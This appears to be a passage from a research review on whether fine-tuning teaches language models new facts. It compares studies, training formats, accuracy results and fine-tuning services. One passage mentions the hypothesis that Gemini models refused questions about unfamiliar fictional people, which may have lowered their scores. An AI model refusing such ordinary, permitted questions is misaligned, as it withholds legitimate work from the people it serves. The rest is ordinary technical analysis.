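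### Questions and answers against articles

The following examples from the paper concern different subjects, but they show what the models had to do in two of the formats:

| Format | Training example | Test question |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | "How many authors has Nadeem Faraz publicly cited as influences on his writing?" Answer: 10 | "How many trails does Leif know about in Yosemite?" |
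| Article | A passage about the shrub *Ephedra khinganica*, which mentions that it grows in 142 valleys of a mountain range | A passage about a legal defense campaign, with the number of its donors left blank |

Training on questions and answers worked best overall. In the grid for Gemini 1.5 Pro with 20 facts, accuracy was 98% for one combination of training, test and fact type, and 20% for another. The highest scores came from training and testing on direct questions. Models generally did better when the test resembled the training, but those trained on questions and answers beat those trained on articles even at filling blanks in articles and finishing them. Article training gave fairly low scores on every test, especially on direct questions.

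That may explain why earlier studies found that fine-tuning taught facts poorly. Many of them trained models on documents and tested them with questions, as Zhao and colleagues did in their Wikipedia experiment. Developers can avoid part of the problem by turning their documents into questions and answers before fine-tuning.

Less repetition of the facts probably does not explain why articles did worse. The passage about the shrub contains about fifteen other numbers, from the length of its stems to the number of seeds it produces in a year. If the other articles were as dense, each fact would have appeared about 80 times in the article dataset, compared with about 39 times in the question-and-answer dataset.

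Zhao and colleagues suspect the cause is what earlier researchers called the random-access problem, in which a model trained on a long document may not be able to recall a fact from the middle of it when asked directly. In the shrub passage, the model learns to produce "142" after several sentences about mountains and rainfall, but a direct question does not include those sentences. Another possible cause is that the number is one of a few hundred tokens in the passage, so it contributes little to the loss, whereas it contributes much more in a ten-word answer. The experiments do not test either explanation.

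The direct questions are also an imperfect measure of rephrased accuracy. In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some may overlap with the training questions, because there are few ways to ask something as simple as how many trails a ranger knows. With 39 training pairs per fact, some test questions could match a training question almost word for word. The casually worded and role-play questions are a better check, and models trained on direct questions did well on those too. But their training data included several wordings of each fact, so the question-and-answer format alone does not explain their success.

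The benefit of rewriting facts may also shrink in larger training runs. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a model from the Russian company Yandex, describes adding rewritten facts to try to improve continued pretraining. The developers rewrote facts as question-and-answer pairs and in other forms, including a mock chronicle of Tsar Peter founding Saint Petersburg. Several of these forms raised scores in small trials, but the gains were no longer statistically significant when the developers combined the methods or trained at a larger scale.

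### Numbers and the quantity of facts

Numerical facts were consistently harder to teach than categorical ones, such as which fossils occur together, and the gap was especially wide after training on articles. When a model got a number wrong, its answer was nearly always of the right order of magnitude but not close to the true value. In the defense campaign example, the model answered 912 donors when the correct number was 578. It seems to have learned only roughly how large such a number should be.

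Zhao and colleagues have no convincing explanation for the gap. Some of it may come from how answers were marked. A number is either right or wrong, but one of their emotional facts is that a baker feels "a profound sense of satisfaction" when her dough rises, and the opposite fact paired with it is that she feels "a surge of exhilaration". A model that answers "joy" might be marked correct for either. The result matters in practice because many of the facts that developers need to update are dates, prices or thresholds. Half the facts in FineTuneBench's Fictional People set were also numbers, which may have lowered its scores.

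Accuracy also fell as the number of facts rose from 20 to about 4,000, even though the researchers increased the training text in proportion and trained for more epochs. They describe the decline as roughly a power law:

accuracy ≈ c × N^(−a)

Here N is the number of facts, and c and a are constants. Under this formula, every tenfold increase in facts multiplies accuracy by the same fraction. For example, if the fraction were 0.8 and accuracy were 90% with 20 facts, accuracy would be 72% with 200 and about 54% with 4,000.

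Three sizes are too few to establish the shape of the curve, and two of them had only one run per dataset. The number of entities also grew with the number of facts, from 1 to 10 to about 200, with 20 facts about each, so the decline could come from the number of facts or from the difficulty of keeping so many entities apart. A company teaching a model the details of 200 products would face both problems.

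### Whether facts and style are different

When other factors were the same, models learned facts about real entities, fictional entities and their own personas roughly equally well. From this, Zhao and colleagues argue that the line between customizing a model and teaching it facts is "a distinction without a difference". For example, a developer could teach a model to write in British English, then as a British person, then as an athlete who plays for England at the World Cup, and finally as if England had won. The last step teaches a fact about the world, but it is hard to say at which step the training stopped being about style.

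OpenAI's advice to fine-tune for style rather than factual recall is a reasonable rule of thumb. Exact numbers, reasoning and long lists of facts lowered accuracy in these experiments, and they are common when teaching facts but rare when teaching a tone. The advice is too pessimistic about small sets of well-prepared facts, though. Fine-tuning has no special difficulty with facts about the outside world, and a developer can teach a model 20 of them with a large set of questions and answers.

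### Reasoning with the learned facts

In the reasoning format, the training examples use a fact in passing. In one example, the question is how many members of the Australian parliament a diplomat might realistically meet in a four-year term. The answer uses the size of the two chambers, includes the fact that Brenton Browder, a fictional High Commissioner, met 107 members, and gives a suggested target of 100 to 110. One test problem is to work out how many miles Leif would cover if he hiked half the trails he knows.

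Models trained on questions and answers could often recall a fact when asked for it directly, but did poorly on reasoning problems. Models trained on reasoning examples did better on those problems but worse on direct questions, and accuracy on reasoning was fairly low with every training format. In FineTuneBench, the models may have failed the derived questions partly because they were trained to answer in a word or two. Short answers cannot fully explain the low accuracy in the Gemini experiments, because the reasoning examples showed the models how to write out their steps.

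Zhao and colleagues link the result to the reversal curse, the failure to learn "B is A" from "A is B". In the diplomat example, the model learns to answer a general question about meetings with Browder's 107. A direct question starts with Browder's name, so the model has to recall the fact in the opposite direction.

The test may slightly exaggerate the difficulty. To solve a reasoning problem, a model must recognize which fact is relevant and then use it correctly. Zhao and colleagues checked that the problems were solvable by putting the relevant information in the prompt, which they note may have hinted at which facts to use. The fine-tuned models had no such hint. Each dataset also used only one training format, so the experiments did not test whether a mixture of direct questions and reasoning problems would teach a model to do both.

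### Translation and JSON as training tasks

Jan, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Data Doping or True Intelligence?*, tested a wider range of training tasks. They collected 126 facts about events such as the Paris Olympics, the fall of the Assad government in Syria and the men's cricket T20 World Cup. They turned each fact into four exercises: answering a question, filling in a blank, translating it from French into English, and converting it to JSON, a structured data format. They fine-tuned five models on each type of exercise separately, then asked rephrased questions about all the facts.

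The experiments also included derived questions written by paid volunteers. One fact was that Donald Trump survived an assassination attempt in July 2024, and its derived question was to list all US presidents who had faced one.

| Training task | Rephrased questions, average of five models | Derived questions, average of five models | Rephrased questions, Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 53% | 24% | 54% |
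| Filling in blanks | 34% | 15% | 21% |
| Converting to JSON | 20% | 16% | 7% |
| Translation | 16% | 12% | 14% |

Jan and colleagues report average accuracy on rephrased questions of 48% for question answering, 32% for blanks, 20% for JSON and 17% for translation. But the scores they list for each model average 53% for question answering and 34% for blanks. The ranking is the same either way, and it held for versions of Qwen2.5 from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters.

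The models could already answer some of the questions before fine-tuning. Four of the five were tested at that stage, and they averaged 8%. After training on translation, the same four averaged 17%, so only about half of that score came from the training. Training on question answering raised their average to 53%.

Jan and colleagues attribute the difference to comprehension, because answering a question requires a model to understand the fact, while translation only requires mapping one string of words to another. The training loss suggests a simpler explanation. When a model translates a French sentence saying that Pakistan lost to the United States, the prompt already contains the winner's name. The model might give "United States" a probability of 0.98 before any training, so the slope of the loss is only −0.02 and the weights barely change. When the prompt asks who beat Pakistan, the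 probability might be 0.05 and the slope −0.95, and the model can reduce the loss only by storing the answer in its weights.

This does not explain why filling in blanks was less effective than answering questions, since the answer is missing from the prompt in both. Filling in blanks probably did worse because the test consisted of questions, which is also why masking did worse than direct questions in FineTuneBench. A test made of blanks might have narrowed the gap, although in the grid by Zhao and colleagues, training on questions did better than training on articles even on article-style tests.

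The derived questions are harder to interpret. For example, to list the presidents who faced assassination attempts, a model needs other knowledge and must include the new fact without being prompted. GPT-4o mini graded the reply against only that fact. The score of 24% shows that the models often failed to mention what they had learned, but it does not show that they were unable to reason with it.

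### Why Gemini learned in these studies but not in FineTuneBench

The Gemini 1.5 models learned far more in these studies than in FineTuneBench, where they could repeat at most 6% of the new facts. The training differed in several ways:

| | Wu and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | Jan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 models | Pro and Flash | Pro and Flash | Flash |
| Facts per training run | 50 to 150 | 20 in most runs | 126 |
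| Question-and-answer pairs per fact | 1 | About 39 | 1 |
| Epochs | Up to 30 | 100 in most runs | Not reported |

The amount of training is the most obvious difference. With 39 pairs and 100 epochs, Zhao and colleagues presented each fact about 3,900 times, compared with at most 30 times in FineTuneBench. The repetition may well have helped, but Gemini 1.5 Flash still answered 54% of the rephrased questions correctly when Jan and colleagues used a single pair per fact. Their grading was lenient, as they told the grader to reject only answers that contradicted the fact. Leniency alone is unlikely to explain the score, because Flash scored only 7% with the same grader after training on JSON.

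*Teaching LLMs How to Learn with Contextual Fine-Tuning* (2025) provides weaker evidence from a medical experiment. Gemini 1.5 Flash was trained for 50 epochs on educational text about 458 exam questions it had previously got wrong. It then answered 37% of them correctly, or 44% with a variant of the training method. The exam is multiple-choice, so some of the correct answers may be lucky guesses.

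Wu and colleagues blamed refusals, which could explain the low scores on fictional people, although the fictional entities that Zhao and colleagues used were just as new to the models. The random-letter names in FineTuneBench may have prompted more refusals than a name like Gotthard Dietrich. But refusals to discuss unfamiliar people do not explain the results on the code questions, where Gemini had already learned the functions but failed to learn their new names.

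That leaves the training settings or the service itself. Like Wu and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues left the learning rate unchanged, but they do not give the batch size or name the service they used, and two of the three work at Google Research. The Gemini scores in FineTuneBench did not rise with more epochs, as they should have if too little repetition had been the only problem. This makes the amount of text a less likely explanation than a setting that kept the weights from changing much, but that is conjecture. The training loss would help to settle this, because a loss that stayed high would mean the training was too weak, while one that fell would mean the models had learned the answers but something about the test prevented them from giving them.

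## Whether newer and larger models do better, and whether this can still be measured

FineTuneBench and the Gemini experiments used commercial models from 2024, and companies have since released much stronger ones. A more capable model is more likely to process two wordings of a question in similar ways, so newer models might lose less accuracy when a question is reworded. Testing this would require training an older and a newer model on the same facts with comparable settings, then asking both the same questions. No such test of newer commercial models has been found, and OpenAI is closing the fine-tuning service that FineTuneBench used for three of its five models.

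### Microsoft's experiment on GPT-4

For comparison, Mecklenburg, Lin and colleagues at Microsoft had earlier fine-tuned a 2023 version of GPT-4 whose training data ended in September 2021 (*Injecting New Knowledge into Large Language Models via Supervised Fine-Tuning*, 2024). They used their own LoRA setup, not a fine-tuning service.

The new facts came from Wikipedia articles on five sports events of 2023: the men's Cricket World Cup, the Women's World Cup in football, the Super Bowl, the Masters golf tournament and the US college basketball championship. A sixth article, on the 2018 football World Cup, served as a control because GPT-4's training data already included plenty about it. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4 correctly answered 71% of the questions about the 2018 World Cup, but only 6% about the Super Bowl and 24% about the basketball championship. It could answer a few questions about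 the 2023 events because organizers had settled some details, such as host cities, before September 2021.

The researchers compared two ways of preparing training data. In token-based scaling, GPT-4 wrote question-and-answer pairs about each section of an article until the pairs were ten times as long as the section. In fact-based scaling, it split the article into single facts, such as "Jon Rahm won the 2023 Masters Tournament", then wrote ten pairs about each one. Both methods also had smaller versions, at one and five times the basic amount. GPT-4 wrote the test questions in the same way, and the researchers excluded only those that exactly matched a training question.

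With token-based scaling, even the smallest training set more than doubled accuracy on all five new events. Doubling means little when the starting accuracy is very low. On the Super Bowl, reaching 13% would have been enough. The fivefold sets brought further large gains, the largest being a relative 79% on the golf. Going from fivefold to tenfold sets helped much less in some cases. Accuracy rose by a relative 27% on the cricket but only 1% on the basketball, and it fell on the 2018 World Cup. Mecklenburg and colleagues suspect that so many questions in one style damaged knowledge that GPT-4 had learned from varied sources.

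The extra questions also missed many facts. Even in the tenfold sets, about 20% had no matching question, while one fact about the Women's World Cup had more than 25. The test questions had the same gaps, which inflated the scores. On a test that covered every fact, the models trained on the fivefold sets scored 13% to 37% lower on the new events in relative terms, so a score of 60% would fall to between 38% and 52%.

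Fact-based scaling gave steadier gains than token-based scaling, and accuracy did not fall on any of the six articles as the sets grew. Some of this advantage may come from the amount of text, because the tenfold fact-based sets were 20 to 29 times as long as the articles, and so at least twice as long as the tenfold token-based sets.

Mecklenburg and colleagues also checked whether the larger sets helped only because the models trained for longer. They compared ten pairs per fact for three epochs with five pairs per fact for six epochs, about the same amount of training. Ten pairs did better on all six articles, though on some by only 3% to 5%. The cricket result is weak evidence, because the five-pair model had badly overfitted. Doubling the epochs also raised some scores by 10 to 15 points, so the main runs, at three epochs, were probably too short.

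GPT-4 trained on ten pairs per fact for three epochs, so it saw each fact 30 times, as often as the models in FineTuneBench's longest runs. After that training, it trailed retrieval on the 2023 events by about as much as GPT-4 without fine-tuning did on the 2018 World Cup. By that measure, it could recall the new facts roughly as well as facts about a famous event from its original training.

GPT-4o, a newer model, answered only 19% of FineTuneBench's reworded questions about fictional people. This doesn't show that GPT-4 learns facts better, because the two models were trained and tested differently. GPT-4 was trained on up to ten wordings of each fact instead of one, its test questions came from nearly the same prompt as its training questions, and its facts concerned real events instead of people with random names. Mecklenburg and colleagues also give no score for GPT-4 on the trained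 questions themselves, so the drop from trained to reworded questions can't be compared between the models. When the training data differ, a high score can't safely be credited to a model's generation.

### Later uses of FineTuneBench

The only known later use of FineTuneBench's data is the University of Cambridge teaching notebook, which used the same version of GPT-4o mini as the original study. No one appears to have published a rerun on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 or later, Amazon's Nova models, Anthropic's Claude or a hosted open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download).

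The notebook does show how easily a comparison across studies could mislead. GPT-4o mini scored 66% on the medical vignettes in Cambridge and 54% in the original study. If the notebook had used a newer model, the 12-point difference might have looked like progress between generations. But the two studies used different selections of questions and different graders, and the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 16 points, which is larger than the difference itself.

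It is therefore unclear whether newer commercial models are better at using facts learned through fine-tuning. Their better reasoning might help with derived questions, such as whether Zihipel weighs over 150 pounds, if they can recall the weight when the question doesn't ask for it directly. GPT-4o often could not recall such facts even when asked directly in new words, and better reasoning alone would not fix that.

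### Model size

Wu and colleagues ranked GPT-4o mini first overall, GPT-3.5 Turbo second and GPT-4o third, which seems to favor small models. OpenAI sells GPT-4o mini as the small version of GPT-4o but has not published the sizes of these models. The ranking doesn't follow age. The version of GPT-3.5 Turbo dated from January 2024, GPT-4o mini from July and GPT-4o from August, so the newest model came last.

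The default training settings may have differed between the models. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, the manual for its own service, defines the learning rate as the rate from the model's original training times a multiplier. If OpenAI's service works the same way, the same multiplier can produce different learning rates for different models. The default multiplier also varies. The Cambridge job specified only the number of epochs, so OpenAI's service chose the multiplier, which was 1.8 for GPT-4o mini. It is 1 in the sample job in OpenAI's manual, which trains GPT-4.1 nano.

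GPT-4o mini may therefore have done well because its default settings happened to suit this task. Wu and colleagues tried other learning rates in small trials and saw no improvement, which is some evidence against this, but they do not report which models they used or how much they changed the rate.

GPT-4o scored higher than GPT-4o mini on the yes-or-no questions about fictional people, but it had a similar lead before it learned anything about them. The scores therefore reflect how each model answers such questions by default more than what it learned.

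There is little other evidence on size. The Gemini scores in FineTuneBench don't help, because neither model learned the facts. Jan and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models of several sizes but found only that the same training task worked best at every size, not that larger models lost less accuracy on new wordings.

A cleaner experiment would take several sizes of model from one family, try a range of learning rates for each, and compare accuracy on rephrased questions once all of them had reached the same training loss. Matching the loss is better than matching accuracy on the trained questions, because models with the same accuracy can still differ in loss. All three OpenAI models scored 100% on the trained news questions, but one may have given the answers a probability of 0.6 and another 0.99.

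### The end of OpenAI's fine-tuning service

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning in stages:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | Organizations that have never fine-tuned a model can no longer start |
| July 2, 2026 | Organizations that have not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days can no longer train new ones |
| January 6, 2027 | Nobody can start a new training job |
| January 14, 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini shut down, along with their fine-tuned versions |

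A customer who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 on the last permitted day will have about a week to use the fine-tuned model. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for all four models, but this does not mean that customers can fine-tune it.

OpenAI explained the closure in an email to developers, though not in its published timeline. Sawers (2026) quotes the email in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*. OpenAI wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than older ones, and that prompting has become cheaper and faster, so "we're seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". A year earlier, it had recommended fine-tuning to businesses as "the tailored option". Sawers, who writes for Tessl, a company that sells tools for supplying coding agents with context, treats the closure as a sign that work is moving toward supplying context.

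The email is about instructions and formats, so it is not evidence that newer models learn facts better or worse. OpenAI never promoted the service mainly for teaching models facts. It recommends SFT for classification, nuanced translation, producing a specific format and correcting failures to follow instructions.

OpenAI does not appear to have opened SFT on GPT-5 or any later model to the public. Its SFT manual lists only GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini and nano. Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, lists GPT-5 only for reinforcement fine-tuning, in a private preview. In reinforcement fine-tuning, a grader scores the model's own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

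That method is poorly suited to new facts because the model must first produce the right answer by chance. If the model gives "45 minutes" a probability of 0.02, it will produce that answer about once in 50 attempts, and training can reinforce it. But one of FineTuneBench's fictional people lives in a city called Wokoxiber. A model that has never seen the name will practically never guess it, so the grader will have no correct answer to reward.

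### What other companies still offer

Microsoft has offered fine-tuning of the 2024 models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, for longer than OpenAI, but not to new customers. In February 2026, a Microsoft employee posting as davevoutila (2026) wrote in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* that from April the company would be the only provider of fine-tuning for those two models. New customers had until March 31 to sign up. Microsoft later extended its retirement dates. As of mid-2026, existing customers could expect to train GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini until at least April 1, 2027, and the GPT-4.1 models until at least April 14. They could then use the fine-tuned models until October 2027.

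Google has moved fine-tuning to Vertex AI, its cloud platform. According to Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API*, the Gemini API has had no model that customers can fine-tune since Google deprecated a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash in May 2025. StreamingMeme's *Google Cloud opens supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Pro* (2026), a short summary of Google's documentation, lists two newer models on Vertex AI, 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite, alongside the older 2.5 series. But in *Allowlist request*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer who could select only the 2.5 models asked for special access to 3.1 Flash-Lite. Some of the newer models may therefore have been open only to approved customers, at least for a time.

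The main options for SFT are:

| Models | Provider | Who can train them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | Microsoft | Existing customers, until at least April 1, 2027 |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | OpenAI | Active existing customers, until January 6, 2027 |
| GPT-4.1 models | Microsoft | Existing customers, until at least April 14, 2027 |
| Gemini 2.5 and some 3.x models | Google | Vertex AI customers, possibly with approval for 3.x |
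| Ministral-3B, Qwen-32B, Llama-3.3-70B, gpt-oss-20b | Microsoft | Customers of its public preview |

Sawers adds that businesses can still fine-tune Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service. All four models in the last row are open-weight, so anyone with suitable hardware can also train them without Microsoft.

### Repeating the 2024 test

Of the five models in FineTuneBench, only GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini are still on these lists. The best remaining way to compare generations is probably to fine-tune GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on Microsoft's service, with their mini versions as a second pair. This would keep the company and the training method constant. Microsoft also discloses that it uses LoRA, while OpenAI did not disclose the method for its own service.

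The main obstacle is access, because a research group that was not already a customer cannot take part. The training itself would take little time. The Cambridge job made 625 weight updates in about 15 minutes. At that rate, FineTuneBench's longest news run, with 1,500 updates, would take about 36 minutes.

Gemini 1.5 learned almost nothing in FineTuneBench, so a test of a newer Gemini model would have no useful baseline. If Gemini 2.5 scored 70%, the improvement could come from a better model or from changes to Google's fine-tuning service.

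The questions would also need updating. News from September 2024 is no longer new to a model whose training data run past that month. The date-change test asked about dates such as September 8, 2025, which have now passed, so declining to answer may no longer be right. Newer models may already know many of the medical guidelines. If the researchers again removed the questions each model could already answer, a model that knew more would be tested on more obscure changes. A fair comparison would use only facts that neither model knew. The fictional people are easier to replace, because Wu and colleagues published the script that generates them.

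Fifty questions per dataset would be too few to detect a moderate improvement. If two models both score near 60%, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them is about 19 points. With all 277 of the original news questions, or as many new ones, the margin would be about 8 points. Since Wu and colleagues found that models learned best from 50 to 150 facts at a time, 277 facts would take at least two training runs per model.

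Microsoft tells customers to use the same system prompt after training as during it, and warns that the model may otherwise not perform as expected. FineTuneBench changed the system prompt in its rephrased news test, so a rerun should test the rephrased questions with both the original system prompt and a new one.

Many newer models can also write out their reasoning before they answer. Google Cloud advises customers to turn this off, or to its lowest setting, for fine-tuned Gemini models, because the training examples leave the reasoning out. That advice suits a narrow task, but it could hide a model's ability to answer derived questions. Asking each question with reasoning on and off would show whether a model that fails to compare two people's weights can no longer recall them or only needs to write them out first.

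Open-weight models avoid most of the problems of access. A researcher can set the learning rate directly and check the probability of every answer token. A company can't withdraw a downloaded copy, so other researchers can repeat the experiment exactly years later. But results from these models may not carry over to the largest commercial ones, which outsiders can train only if the developer offers a service.

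## Training on one wording or on many

FineTuneBench mostly gave models one wording per fact and found poor results. Zhao and colleagues and Mecklenburg and colleagues used many wordings and found better results, but the three studies also differed in their models, facts and grading. In July 2026, O'Neill and colleagues reported an experiment that kept those the same and changed only the training data. They taught invented facts to Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, two small models from the Chinese company Alibaba, whose open weights let them control the training closely. They compared repeated-statement training, which repeats the same sentence about a fact, with varied training, which uses many differently worded statements of the fact and questions about it.

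### Stating a fact and using it

The collection has 247 invented facts, most of which contradict ordinary knowledge. One is the fact about Zorvathine, the metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. In repeated-statement training, the model saw the same sentence in two fixed formats. In varied training, it saw 24 examples per fact, which Claude Sonnet 5 had written. They were of four kinds, which might look like this for the Tarnmouth ferry:

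- Rewording: The crossing from Tarnmouth to Selk Island takes three quarters of an hour.
- Question and answer: How long is the ferry trip to Selk Island from Tarnmouth? 45 minutes.
- Consequence: A passenger who boards at Tarnmouth at 9:00 reaches Selk Island at 9:45.
- Contrast: The old timetable gave 60 minutes, but the crossing now takes 45.

Each fact received 24 weight updates under either kind of training, in most runs through LoRA. Claude wrote the test questions separately, in five types:

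| Type | What the question asks about Zorvathine | Strictly correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | How it changes between solid and liquid | It turns liquid below −10 °C |
| Paraphrase | What a temperature under −10 °C does to it | It melts |
| Application | How to liquefy a solid piece | Chill it to under −10 °C |
| Composition | Whether a vessel made of it could hold liquid nitrogen and stay solid | No, because the vessel would melt in the cold |
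| Counterfactual | How its reaction to cooling differs from that of other metals | It melts |

Recall and paraphrase questions measure accuracy on rephrased questions, and the other three types are derived questions. Only lenient grading accepts an answer that just states the fact, so the difference between the lenient and strict scores is the share of answers in which the model stated the fact without using it.

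That difference was 26 to 28 points with repeated statements, and varied training cut it to 3 to 4 points. The results were similar for Qwen3-4B with LoRA, Qwen3-4B with full fine-tuning, and Qwen3-8B with LoRA.

The models had learned the repeated facts well enough to answer recall and paraphrase questions accurately, but they lost most of their points on the derived questions. When O'Neill and colleagues raised the number of updates from 24 to 192, accuracy on the recall and paraphrase questions stayed high, but accuracy on the derived questions did not consistently improve. Similarly, GPT-4o mini saw one wording per fact in FineTuneBench and could recall details of the fictional people but not apply them.

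The training loss may explain this. If every training answer is the same sentence, the model can lower the loss by producing that sentence in response to almost any prompt. When asked about the vessel of liquid nitrogen, it gives Zorvathine's melting point and stops. With 24 different prompts and answers, this no longer works, because the model has to use the prompt to predict the answer.

### The synthetic biographies

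The idea that varied wording matters comes largely from 2023 experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li. They trained small models from scratch, so they knew every sentence the models had seen. They used a script to generate 100,000 fictional people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. For each person, the script produced a six-sentence biography, with one sentence per attribute, each chosen from about 50 templates. In the basic version, every person had one biography and the attributes always came in the same order.

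Allen-Zhu and Li first trained the models on everyone's biographies. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested them on questions about the other half.

| Biographies of each person | Accuracy on the test half |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, sentences in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, sentences in five random orders | 70% |
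| Five wordings, sentences in random order | 96.6% |

With one biography per person, the models could reproduce the text almost perfectly and still fail to answer questions about it. A larger model with 682 million parameters also failed after 1,350 passes through the biographies. More than half of the 9.7% accuracy came from birth dates, which always appeared right after the name. The models answered 33% of the birth-date questions correctly and did poorly on the other attributes.

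Changing the order of the sentences helped more than changing their wording. To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li used probes, simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from the numbers inside a model. In a model trained on one biography per person, a probe identified the employer nearly 100% of the time at the word just before the employer's name, but only about 2% of the time at earlier words. The model had linked the employer to the preceding sentences rather than to the person, and a question that gives only the person's name leaves those sentences out.

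With five shuffled biographies per person, nearly all six attributes could be recovered by the probes as soon as the name had appeared. In a second test, the model was given only a name, and the probes' accuracy closely tracked the accuracy on questions. Shuffling works because the name is the only thing that comes before the employer in every version. The finding also supports Zhao and colleagues' suggested explanation for the poor results of training on articles, where each fact follows the same long run of sentences.

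The biographies are a narrow test. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) uses an adapted version of them and notes that none of the facts in that version can be derived from the others. The questions therefore measure recall rather than reasoning.

Allen-Zhu and Li also added variety while the models were first learning language, whereas a developer who fine-tunes starts with a model already trained on much of the internet. That may be why Qwen3 could answer recall questions after training on a single statement. In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li added a second group of 100,000 "celebrities", each with five shuffled biographies. Accuracy on the people with only one biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their biographies had not changed. Adding ordinary text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect. Varying how some facts are presented can therefore help a model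 store others, but apparently only if they take a similar form.

### Ways of producing varied text

Manuals and internal documents rarely state a fact more than once or twice, so a developer usually has to create the other wordings. Ovadia and colleagues found earlier that training on paraphrases of a document helps. Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime*, tested how much text this takes when the source is small. They trained Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta, on 117 news articles from 2023 and 2024 and asked it 468 questions about them.

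Training on the original articles alone gave only modest gains. Accuracy rose steadily as the researchers increased the number of new versions of each article from 1 to 40. Using four prompts to generate these versions worked better than using one prompt for paraphrases. The four prompts asked for a very simple version, a Wikipedia-style version, a terse and difficult version, and a set of questions and answers. With all four, the model came within a few points of its score when given the right article. Llama-2-7B's own paraphrases worked as well as GPT-4o's, so a developer may not need a stronger model to write them.

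Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPA*, took the same approach much further. They wrote seven prompts, modeled on human study methods, and used them repeatedly on each document. The prompts were for generating key concepts, a mind map, implications, probing questions with answers, a case study, a teacher's explanation and a discussion between two readers. In the main test, they used Qwen2.5-7B to generate the new texts, trained it on them, and then asked it 974 questions about 200 short Wikipedia passages.

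| Training text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 31.3% |
| SEAL | 74.2% |
| Paraphrases | 86.9% |
| Questions and answers | 89.6% |
| Active Reading | 90.3% |
| SPA's seven prompts | 91.3% |
| None, but with the passage in the prompt | 91.4% |

SEAL uses reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the texts, rewarding texts that raise test scores. It did best when the amount of text was small, but its writing became repetitive. A compression program could shrink SEAL's texts by a factor of about 19, compared with about 4 for SPA's. Active Reading has a model invent a separate study strategy for each document. SPA's lead over Active Reading and over plain questions and answers is too small to mean much, since each score has a margin of error of about 2 points.

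The fine-tuned model did almost as well without the passages as the original model did with them, but this took about 120 million tokens of training text. That is 4,000 times as much as the source, or about 600,000 tokens for each 150-token passage. Training on 22 million tokens gave most of the benefit, with accuracy reaching 87.7%, and the last fivefold increase added less than 4 points.

Results also varied with the material. Tang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 455 million tokens of text about 265 much longer documents, and its accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose only from 39% to 57%. On questions that combine several news articles, SPA raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 61% to 87% with 15 million tokens. The high starting score suggests that the model could already answer or guess many of those questions.

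A method that needs fewer resources varies the training text by corrupting it. *KItCAT* (Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues, 2026) replaced random input tokens with other tokens or a mask symbol each time the model trained on a document, but left the tokens it had to predict unchanged. For instance, "Michael Chen continues to lead product development" might become "Michael ensures continues to lead product development", and the model would still have to predict "lead" after "to". Because the corruption changes every epoch, the model never receives exactly the same input twice and cannot rely on one exact string of words.

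The method worked best when it changed about 15% to 30% of the tokens. These results are for the open-weight model Mistral-7B on questions about 24 fictional companies. The researchers estimated the computation in quadrillions of arithmetic operations, including any used to write new text.

| Training text | Cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 13.6% |
| Original, masked | 30 | 27.6% |
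| With many paraphrases | 198 | 27.4% |
| With many descriptions of related entities | 295 | 36.1% |
| With many descriptions of related entities, masked | 295 | 53.1% |

Masking matched the accuracy of training on paraphrases with about 15% of the resources. It also raised accuracy by 17 points when the text was already varied, without using more resources. The gains were much smaller on other models. Across four document collections, masking raised average accuracy from 17.8% to 19.9% for Qwen3-14B and from 13.9% to 14.8% for Llama-2-7B. Masking is worth trying because it uses so few resources, but even the best-performing model answered almost half of the questions about the companies incorrectly.

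If the amount of training text is fixed, more wordings of each fact leave less room for other facts. In *AutoDataBench*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2026) had AI models design training data under such a limit for Talkie, a model previously trained only on text published before 1931, so that later facts would be new to it. One of the AI models, Kimi-3, at first wrote up to ten questions about each source. When it instead kept five and added paraphrases of them, Talkie's accuracy on 1,000 multiple-choice questions rose from 58.9% to 61.5%. This is consistent with varied wording being helpful, but the increase is within the margin of error, and Yuan and colleagues did not isolate its cause.

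### Overlap between training and test questions

Varied training often includes questions, and language models usually write both these and the test questions. A model might therefore do well because it has already seen something very close to the test. The biography experiments show that training on questions can matter. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into the original training, accuracy on the other half exceeded 85%, even with one biography per person. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to studying to pass a test, because the model first learned the facts from the questions and only later connected them to the biographies.

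The objection is stronger for O'Neill and colleagues, because some of their training examples spelled out consequences of the fact. An example about a Zorvathine tank in the cold would give away the answer about the vessel. They therefore trained models on 24 examples that only recalled or restated the fact. The gap between lenient and strict accuracy was 5.4 points, compared with 27.4 points after the same number of updates on repeated statements. The models could still apply the facts, so leaked answers do not explain the main result.

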